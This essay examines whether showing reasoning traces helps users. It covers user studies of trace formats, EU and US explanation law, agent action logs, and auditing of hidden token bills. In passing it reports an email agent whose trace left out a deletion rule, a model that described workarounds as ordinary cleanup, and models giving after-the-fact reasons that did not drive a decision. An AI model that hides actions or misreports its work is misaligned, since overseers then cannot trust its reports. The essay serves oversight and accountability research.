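Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. In an example from one of their prompts, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The plain step-by-step format calculates that Anna has 7 apples, then adds Elsa's 5 to get 12. The plan-first format starts with a plan to find Anna's number and add the two, then does the calculation. The sub-problem format includes "How many apples does Anna have?" as a separate question and answers it before moving on.

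The other three formats were a bare answer, the steps from one of five attempts with a count of how many attempts agreed, and a general template for that type of problem followed by its application. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, which averaged about four steps. Its actual trace is hidden, so people read steps it wrote as part of its answer. The researchers planted a single error in some of the texts and asked people which step, if any, was wrong. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct text.

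| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority of five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Sub-problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Readers located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms when the reasoning was shown as plain steps. With sub-problems, they located errors almost as well but raised the most false alarms. They did badly on both measures with plans, perhaps because they had to check the plan, the working, and whether the working followed the plan.

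False alarms matter more in a product than in this experiment, because most of what a good model writes is correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 texts contain an error. At the rates above, readers of plain steps would locate about 10 errors and raise 7 false alarms, while readers of plans would locate about 6 and raise 17. Most alarms raised by readers of plain steps would be justified, compared with only about a quarter of those raised by readers of plans.

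These rates are based on very few judgments. Each person saw each format once in the error task, so each format had at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and flawed texts. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 people raising a false alarm for plain steps and 5 of 24 for sub-problems, a difference that could easily be chance. The 38-point difference between plain steps and plans in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance.

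People also judged the same problem in all six formats, so by the third or fourth version they had probably worked out the answer. The random order kept this from favouring any one format, but the repetition made errors easier to find than they would be for someone reading a single explanation. The comparison with sub-problems and templates is also uneven, because only those two formats had errors planted in factual questions as well as in arithmetic and logic problems.

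### The same steps in a different layout

Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the texts differed in wording and length as well as structure. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked on the screen. Each of the 125 participants checked ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in one of four layouts.

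One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The graph layout puts the number of tiles across and the tile size in separate boxes, with arrows to a box for the width in inches. Another arrow leads from there to a box for the width in feet. If that last box showed 6 feet instead of 5, the reader would only need to check the arrow leading to it. A second layout presents the steps as lines of simple computer code. The third keeps ordinary sentences but shows them one step at a time beside the problem, with a short list of the given facts and a separate colour for each quantity.

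| Layout | Error detection | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People who used the graph did 12 points better at finding errors than people who read plain text, and they took about seven seconds less. Interactive text alone gave a 7-point improvement, so more than half of the benefit did not require a diagram. That part may have come from the colours, the list of facts or seeing one step at a time, but the experiment did not test these features separately.

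Structure helped in this study, whereas plans seemed to hurt in the study by Lim and colleagues. Both results make sense if people catch more mistakes when they have less to check. A plan adds claims to check, while colours and arrows make the existing claims easier to follow. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also fit this explanation, since a route drawn on the maze helped people catch errors but the same route written in words did not.

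Zhou and colleagues drew their solutions from a pool of 450 flawed and 50 correct ones, so the researchers learned much more about missed errors than about false alarms. A layout that just made people more suspicious would do well with such a pool. The solutions also had only four to seven steps, while a real trace may have hundreds.

### Finding the way through a long trace

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small reasoning model that wrote more than 15,000 tokens on average for mathematics questions, which is about 11,000 words, or 45 minutes of reading. The paper's system turns a trace from DeepSeek's R1 into an interactive map. A second model sorts the steps into four phases and writes a short summary of each: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. One version of the map shows the phases as blocks,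 and the other shows them as a timeline on which longer phases take up more space. In both, the user can click through to the original text.

Eighteen people used both maps (the blocks and the timeline) and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. With the maps, they described the model's strategy better (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text) and generally found the work easier. But the maps did not help them decide whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. One of the problems was to add 48 and half of 48, so there was little room for the maps to improve accuracy. The maps also did not save a significant amount of time.

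The maps did show how much of a trace can be repetition. In the trace for the addition problem, 65% of the steps checked or refined the first solution. In the trace for a problem about the number of years between two events, 88% did. One participant noticed that the model had already solved the problem by the end of the second phase in all three traces.

A product could therefore save readers a lot of time by collapsing checks that confirm the first answer. It should leave open any check that changes the answer, such as the one that turned 3 into 21 in the earlier greatest common divisor example. This would depend on the second model to tell the two kinds of check apart. ReTrace links every phase to the original steps, so users can catch a wrong label by reading them, but a user who reads only the summaries would not notice the mistake.

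Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, suggest directing readers to the steps most worth checking. They would rank each step by a simple product:

priority = uncertainty about the step × weight of the conclusions that depend on it

In the trace for 1071 and 462, every later division depends on the first remainder, 147. If the model were equally unsure of all its steps, the formula would therefore rank the step that produces 147 first. Conklin and North present the formula as an idea to test. They warn that users must always be able to inspect low-scoring steps, because the software could be wrong about which conclusions depend on them.

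### The mistakes that readers miss

A layout can only draw attention to what is in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one AI verdict, with an explanation, on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers had removed a necessary step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

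| Planted flaw | Reported an error | Missed the flaw and still relied heavily on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | Not applicable |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

About 15% of people reported an error even when there was none. The share who reported an error rose by 24 points when steps were missing, and by more than 50 points when the reasoning contained contradictions or invented details. The last column shows how many people missed the flaw and rated their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system at least 5 out of 7.

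People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 compared with 4.21 out of 7). Those who noticed a flaw agreed less (3.30). Noticing it may have lowered their agreement, or people who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for flaws. The researchers could not tell which, because they could not assign people to notice a flaw.

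Missing steps are also the most common flaw in the explanations models actually write. The researchers had GPT-5.2 examine explanations from six models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because readers can often fill in the missing step correctly.

Automatic checking is also worse at catching missing steps than contradictions, although clear instructions help. Six models caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Automatic checking caught 31% of the missing steps when the instructions were a general request to find errors, and 79% when they listed the kinds of error to look for, with no more false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised this to 90%, but also led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations. A product could give its users a similar list, though the study tested the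 idea only on models.

### Confident and hesitant wording

*Critical or Compliant?* also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "possibly" in some and "clearly" or "without doubt" in others. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone made no clear difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

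The paper describes this as confident wording suppressing the detection of errors, but such wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. The three rates for tone average about 46%, compared with 58% for the three planted flaws, so the tone rates appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. However, the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did cause people to miss some real errors.

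In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues found that tone also affected trust and decisions. They had 68 people check an AI's answers to six yes-or-no factual questions. Some explanations ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with an expression of doubt, and some with neither. Half the explanations contained a deliberate flaw. The researchers also varied when people saw the reasoning.

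| What people saw | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| No statement | 3.97 | 91% |
| Statement of doubt | 3.75 | 84% |
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% |
| Reasoning at once | 3.92 | 89% |
| Reasoning after a delay | 3.91 | 95% |
| Reasoning on demand | 4.03 | 88% |

Tone and the quality of the reasoning both affected trust and decisions, while timing had no significant effect on either. A single closing sentence expressing certainty or doubt changed acceptance by 12 points, while a flaw in the reasoning changed it by 8. The researchers paired certainty and doubt equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so people could not use the closing sentence to judge whether the reasoning was right.

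The 8-point drop for flawed reasoning does not show that people caught wrong answers, because flawed reasoning can accompany a correct answer. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly says no. The flawed explanation places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion anyway. Anyone who rejected the answer because of this explanation would have noticed a real error in the reasoning but ended up wrong about Miami. Showing reasoning can therefore reduce reliance on correct answers too, which is a real drawback if the model often reaches them through faulty reasoning.

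The studies conflict on whether tone affects trust, perhaps because they changed it in different ways. Sun and colleagues added an explicit statement about the model's confidence, which is hard to miss. *Critical or Compliant?* changed a few words within the argument, and people could rely on their own moral views. In both studies, confident wording made people less critical of either the reasoning or the answer. A company that can't match its model's tone to the model's accuracy would do better to keep the tone neutral.

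### When the reasoning appears

The study by Sun and colleagues was too small to rule out a moderate effect of timing. Each person saw only one kind of timing, so each group had just 22 or 23 people. Acceptance was 7 points higher when the reasoning came after a delay than when people had to ask for it, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points.

The experiment also never showed the reasoning before the answer, even though a reasoning model works in that order. The reasoning appeared with the answer, shortly after it, or at the press of a button. The delay came after people had seen the answer, so it could not give them time to think for themselves first, as the delay in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues did.

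The paper does not report how many people in the on-demand group pressed the button. If most of them did, the experiment compared three ways of reading the same text, so we should expect similar results.

### Links to evidence

Readers can catch some mistakes only by comparing the text with something outside it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence in the papers. The tool also lists, in red, relevant claims that the answer left out. Omissions are the kind of flaw that readers are worst at noticing.

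Twenty-six researchers at NASA used it to edit an AI-written text of about 300 words on Mars missions. They edited a second text with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the sources. Their trust in the AI was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how much of the AI's draft survived, leaving out common words such as "the":

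reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ number of words in the longer version)

An unedited draft scores 1. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, so people changed about a quarter of the words in both cases. The difference was not statistically significant.

This formula measures how much people edit, not whether they catch mistakes. A researcher who leaves the draft unchanged scores 1, whether they checked every claim and found no errors or checked nothing. Correcting a single wrong number hardly changes the score, while rewriting the style changes it a lot. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count the errors people fixed, so PaperTrail may have helped people find errors without changing how much they rewrote.

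People also had little chance to act on their doubts. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and the system averaged about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said the time limit made them depend on the AI more. Others found the screen cluttered, and people rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary links. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because slow responses had kept them from engaging with the tool.

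Links to sources helped in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people could answer a two-choice question by glancing at a source. Checking a synthesis of four technical papers takes far longer, even when a tool finds the right passages. Links seem most useful when they lead to a sentence that lets readers confirm or refute a specific claim in a few seconds.

### What people like and what helps them

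Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and sub-problems although plain steps serve them better. The preference was slight, as 13 of the 50 chose plans as their favourite, 11 chose sub-problems and 11 chose plain steps. The gap was wider when people named the format that made them confident in a decision, with 16 choosing plans, 15 sub-problems and only 4 plain steps. Readers shown plans had located little more than half of the errors.

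People judged the formats more accurately when the question was more specific. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps, more than chose any other format. A company that surveys its users would therefore learn more by asking what helped them find a particular error than by asking which display they prefer.

People sometimes prefer the most effective layout, but not always. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the graph was both the favourite and the most effective layout. In the ReTrace study, 17 of 18 people preferred one of the maps, which helped them understand the model's strategy but made no difference to how well they judged its answers. PaperTrail did worse on usability but made people more sceptical, which may have been what they needed.

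Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues asked for separate steps, evidence they could check, and a summary that they could expand into the full reasoning. Several also wanted the AI to say how certain it was, and one said that such statements showed how much to trust it. The statements in that experiment were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, but people still took them as a sign of the AI's reliability.

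Conklin and North plan to compare an ordinary chat, a chat with raw reasoning, and a workspace in which users can inspect and revise the reasoning. They will count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They say that if a large enough study finds almost no benefit from the workspace, that would count against their design even if users preferred it.

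## Does accountability require that users see the reasoning?

Companies can be accountable without showing every user the reasoning trace. A person affected by a decision needs the reasons for it, and a customer needs a record of what an agent did and what the vendor charged for. When something goes wrong, somebody must be able to investigate. Only an investigation is likely to require the trace itself, and the company can give it to a regulator or court without showing it to everyone.

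### The EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a company makes about a person "solely" by automated means, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that an automated score can itself count as the decision if it plays a determining role in the outcome, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts. These rights can therefore apply even when an employee signs the final decision.

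In a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the CJEU explained what a company has to tell people about automated assessments of them. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the decision. An expert for a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores from the same calculation, so that she could check the company's account.

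In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU required the company to explain in plain language "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she could understand which data it had used and how. The judges ruled out both a complex formula and a "detailed description of all the steps", because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

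The case did not involve a language model, but sending someone a reasoning trace would probably not meet the duty, because a trace is a long account of steps that often includes false starts. A short, readable summary would not meet it either if it gave reasons the company did not apply. The duty thus requires a faithful explanation, and neither traces nor summaries are reliably faithful.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company can't settle that question itself and must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. If an explanation depended on a vendor's hidden trace, the vendor could presumably ask a judge to keep the trace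 from the customer, but could not refuse to show it to the judge.

### Decisions that people make with AI

Many decisions fall outside the GDPR right because a person makes them with an AI's help. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body that uses an algorithm to flag people for officials to investigate for fraud. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, can cover such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask the organisation that used the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in education, employment and public benefits.

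Probably no one can use this right yet. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But under an amendment that the European Union published in July, the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, there are probably no high-risk systems for the right to cover.

Even then, the Act will not cover a high-risk system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls the lack of retroactive effect a structural gap. Another gap, AlgoSoc warns, is that operators may wrongly classify their own systems as low-risk, for instance by saying that the AI only does preparatory work.

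Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it therefore does not apply to consumer credit. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule, which applies whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

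US law requires less detail but applies whether or not the lender used a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific main reasons or tell applicants how to get them. The lender must give reasons it actually considered, and cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the official commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

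### One loan refusal

Suppose a woman who takes home €2,400 a month asks a bank for a loan with repayments of €300 a month. An employee gives a reasoning model her bank statements and follows its recommendation to refuse the loan. The bank allows all loan repayments to total at most 35% of income. The model counted €620 of existing repayments: €300 for a car, €170 for a credit card and €150 that she sends to her brother.

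(620 + 300) ÷ 2,400 = 38.3%

The €150 is a gift, not a repayment. Without it, the share would be 32.1% and she would qualify. The table shows what she could do with each kind of explanation and whether it would probably meet the legal duties.

| What the bank sends | Can she find the mistake? | EU duty | US duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace, several pages long, with one line reading "€150 monthly to same surname, maybe informal loan, count it" | Yes, if she reads that far | Probably not met, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand | Doubtful, because she has to pick out the main reason herself |
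| A summary: "Compared income with existing commitments and found the loan unaffordable" | No | Probably not met, because it does not say which data counted | Probably met |
| A list: the three repayments, the 35% limit, and a note that she would have qualified with repayments of €540 or less | Yes, at once | Probably met, if these factors really decided the case | Met, with more detail than necessary |

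The list is the most useful to her because it gives facts she knows better than the bank does. A better summary could include the same facts, but one made by condensing the trace might omit the €150. The trace would be more useful to whoever handles her complaint at the bank, because it shows why the model counted the transfer.

She is not the user of this system. A "Show reasoning" panel would appear on the employee's screen, while she would get a letter. Showing the employee more reasoning might hurt her chances, because people in several experiments followed wrong advice more often when they saw the reasoning behind it.

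The duty to explain falls on the bank, which may receive only a summary from the model's vendor. The CJEU held that the complexity of an automated system does not excuse a company from explaining it, and a vendor's secrecy presumably does not either. The bank can avoid the problem by having the model extract the repayments from the statements and an ordinary program apply the 35% rule. It would then know exactly which figures led to the refusal, although the model could still misread a transfer.

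### Checking the reasons without the trace

If the model weighs the whole application itself, the list of factors may be unreliable, because a model asked for its reasons afterwards may give respectable ones that played no part in the decision. The bank or a regulator can check the list by changing one fact and running both versions of the application many times, since the model may not give the same answer every time. Suppose the model approves the original application in 4 runs out of 100, and in 95 out of 100 when the €150 in repayments is removed. The repayments clearly mattered. But if changing only the applicant's address raises the approvals from 4 to 60, an important reason is missing from the list.

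That reason might also be unlawful. As Górski notes, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who learns that her address counted against her can argue that the bank broke this rule, but she wouldn't know to argue this if she were shown a list that mentions only repayments.

Explanations can also differ in what they let a person do. In one of Górski's examples, a 55-year-old who is refused a loan learns that age contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that anyone aged 50 or younger would have qualified. The applicant can't become younger, but can use the information to argue that the lender discriminates. By contrast, advice to cancel some credit cards could help the applicant get the loan, but doesn't show whether the refusal was fair.

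Górski argues that technical explanations often tell consumers little they can use, and that the right to an explanation should be read to include a legal justification for the decision as well as the technical explanation. This would help the woman in the example, who needs to know the bank's rule as well as the figures. But a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any refusal, so the justification can only supplement an account of the factors that decided the case.

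### What an agent did

When an agent acts for a customer, the most important record is the record of what it did. Suppose a travel agent built on a reasoning model books the Harbour Hotel for €340, and the customer later finds that the booking is non-refundable.

| Record | What it contains | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | "14:02, Harbour Hotel, two nights, €340, non-refundable rate, booking confirmed" | What the agent did |
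| Approval record | "14:01, customer pressed Approve on: Book the Harbour Hotel, €340?" | What the customer agreed to |
| Progress update | "Found a room within budget. Booking it now." | What the agent reported at the time |
| Reasoning trace | "Non-refundable is €40 cheaper and keeps us under budget. Take that." | Perhaps why the agent chose this rate |

The first two records are enough to show that the agent booked a room without telling the customer it was non-refundable. The trace would help the developer prevent the same mistake, but it matters little to whether the customer should get the money back. An approval record is only useful if it keeps the exact text shown on the screen, because an entry showing only that the customer approved the booking would suggest that they had accepted its terms.

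Action logs can also show what reasoning text leaves out or plays down. The email agent in Yong and colleagues' experiment never mentioned the deletion rule in its trace, but a log of its tool calls would have exposed it. Similarly, a record of the changed code would show the workarounds that GPT-6 Astra called ordinary cleanup.

A progress update is weaker evidence than a log because it may describe something that has not happened yet. In Anthropic's sample, the agent writes that it is editing a file, then issues the instruction to edit it as a separate item. Neither proves that the edit succeeded, but the software that carries out the instruction can record whether it did. That software often belongs to the developer, who then does not need to rely on the model or its vendor. A customer whose agent runs entirely on the vendor's servers has only the vendor's log.

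The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. The July amendment delayed this requirement too, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment (FEDIL, *AI Act update*, 2026). The travel agent in the example would probably not count as high-risk, so its developer decides what records to keep.

### Paying for text that the customer cannot read

Vendors charge for hidden reasoning, so developers can't check their bills against the text they receive and have to trust the vendor's count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports one request in which a reasoning model used 2,624 reasoning tokens, about eight times as many as the answer contained.

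In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside auditor could catch a vendor that overstated its token count. They acted as a dishonest vendor and evaded all three auditing methods they tested, which came from earlier research. They do not accuse any company of overcharging.

One method, CoIn, requires the vendor to commit to a trace by giving the auditor a kind of digital fingerprint of it. The auditor then samples blocks of 256 tokens and checks whether their meanings fit each other and the answer. But a copy of a genuine block fits as well as the original. Researchers who repeated the whole trace increased the token count by 1,469% on average without being detected, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of $1,569. An auditor could reject exact copies, but when the researchers added a few stray tokens to each copy to avoid this, they still inflated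 the count by 687%.

The second method, PALACE, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. When Hoque and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers at greater length without changing their meaning, the estimate rose by 30%, so the vendor could charge for more reasoning without looking suspicious. Because PALACE also learns from examples the vendor supplies, false examples could raise the estimate by 247%.

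Showing the trace would not fully solve the problem. The same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens. A model might produce "remainder" as one token or as "remain" and "der", and a reader can't tell which. Hoque and colleagues used this ambiguity against the third method, which checks whether a vendor's counts are statistically plausible when the customer can read the trace. By overstating some counts and understating others, they inflated the total by about 51%. That is far below 1,469%, but the methods differ in other ways, so the difference does not measure how much the visible trace helped.

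A vendor could also inflate a customer's bill with reasoning that the model actually wrote. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a vendor might secretly add an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can", and points out that publishing the reasoning would not prevent this. A customer who read the trace might notice the padding but would find it hard to prove that the vendor caused it, because models also repeat themselves without such an instruction.

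Customers can limit the cost without reading the reasoning. Anthropic lets developers set a strict maximum on the total tokens used for the reasoning and the answer, although Anthropic counts the tokens. A fixed price per request would make the count irrelevant to the bill, but the vendor would then save money by having the model reason less.

Hoque and colleagues argue that an auditor needs evidence the vendor does not control to confirm a token count. An independent party could rerun the request. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof could also confirm what the vendor's computers did. Hardware and cryptographic checks could in principle verify a bill without showing the customer the trace, so a vendor's wish to prevent copying does not justify leaving its bills unchecked.

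### Who can investigate

An investigator often needs to compare many cases. Suppose the bank's model counts money sent to relatives as a debt 60% of the time when the recipient has a foreign name and 20% of the time otherwise. An applicant who could read her own trace would see a questionable line about her brother, but no applicant could see the pattern from her own trace alone. An equality body that could examine several thousand applications would find the pattern, even without the traces. The traces might then show whether the model had commented on the names.

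EU regulators have recently gained some of the powers they would need. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to issue binding requests for information and evaluate models itself, according to FEDIL. A request could presumably cover reasoning traces. Under the July amendment, the AI Office also supervises most AI products built on their maker's own model. It can inspect premises, fine companies for misleading answers, and penalize them for each day they refuse to cooperate. Companies under investigation keep some protection for their business secrets, but the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

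The bank in the example would normally answer to a national regulator instead, because it uses another company's model. An equality body can ask that regulator for documents the AI Act requires, and the regulator must get them from the bank or the vendor if necessary. This may not work everywhere yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several countries had not appointed all their authorities a year after the deadline.

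A right of access is also useless if nobody has kept the trace. A refused applicant may take months to complain, and a pattern of discrimination may take years to emerge. Anthropic's 30-day retention of business customers' data for Claude Fable 5 would be far too short for most such cases. But keeping every trace for years would put privacy at risk, since traces can contain private information that isn't in the answer. A company could keep the traces of loan decisions for as long as applicants can appeal, and delete those of casual conversations much sooner.

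### Depending on the vendor's word

The strongest reason to show traces more widely is that vendors decide what everyone else sees. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues that outsiders have few ways to check whether a summary matches the trace, or whether the trace matches the model's actual reasoning. They also can't look inside the model unless the vendor publishes it. Dun & Bradstreet's contradictory explanation shows that the problem occurs in practice. Regulators have limited staff and may never examine a particular product, whereas thousands of users might come across a fault that nobody thought to investigate. Developers who read Gemini's traces often found such faults in their own prompts.

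Users who can read the reasoning trace still depend on the vendor that supplies it, and most cannot confirm that it is complete or that it shows what determined the model's answer. A bank customer would still need the bank's figures, and a developer who doubted a bill would still need an independent count. Showing the trace would help some users spot mistakes, but it would not give any of them the power to demand an answer.

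Asimov's Addendum proposes different levels of access for different groups, not full disclosure to everyone. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, researchers would get enough data to test whether traces are informative, and regulators would get auditable decision processes. The CJEU takes a similar approach to trade secrets, letting a judge see more than the person who brings the case. Business access is the hardest to reconcile with protection against copying, because a rival could pose as a customer. A vendor could reduce that risk by releasing only the trace of a disputed decision.

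Some developers already hold encrypted copies of the model's reasoning trace, which could make them less dependent on the vendor's files. A bank that uses Claude, for example, could store Anthropic's encrypted copy with the loan file. If the applicant sued, a court could order Anthropic to decrypt it under an expert's supervision, even if Anthropic had deleted its own copy. Anthropic does not offer the copies for this purpose, and decryption would be impossible if it no longer had the key. But the bank could preserve the trace without being able to read it, and a rival posing as a customer would learn nothing from the encrypted text.
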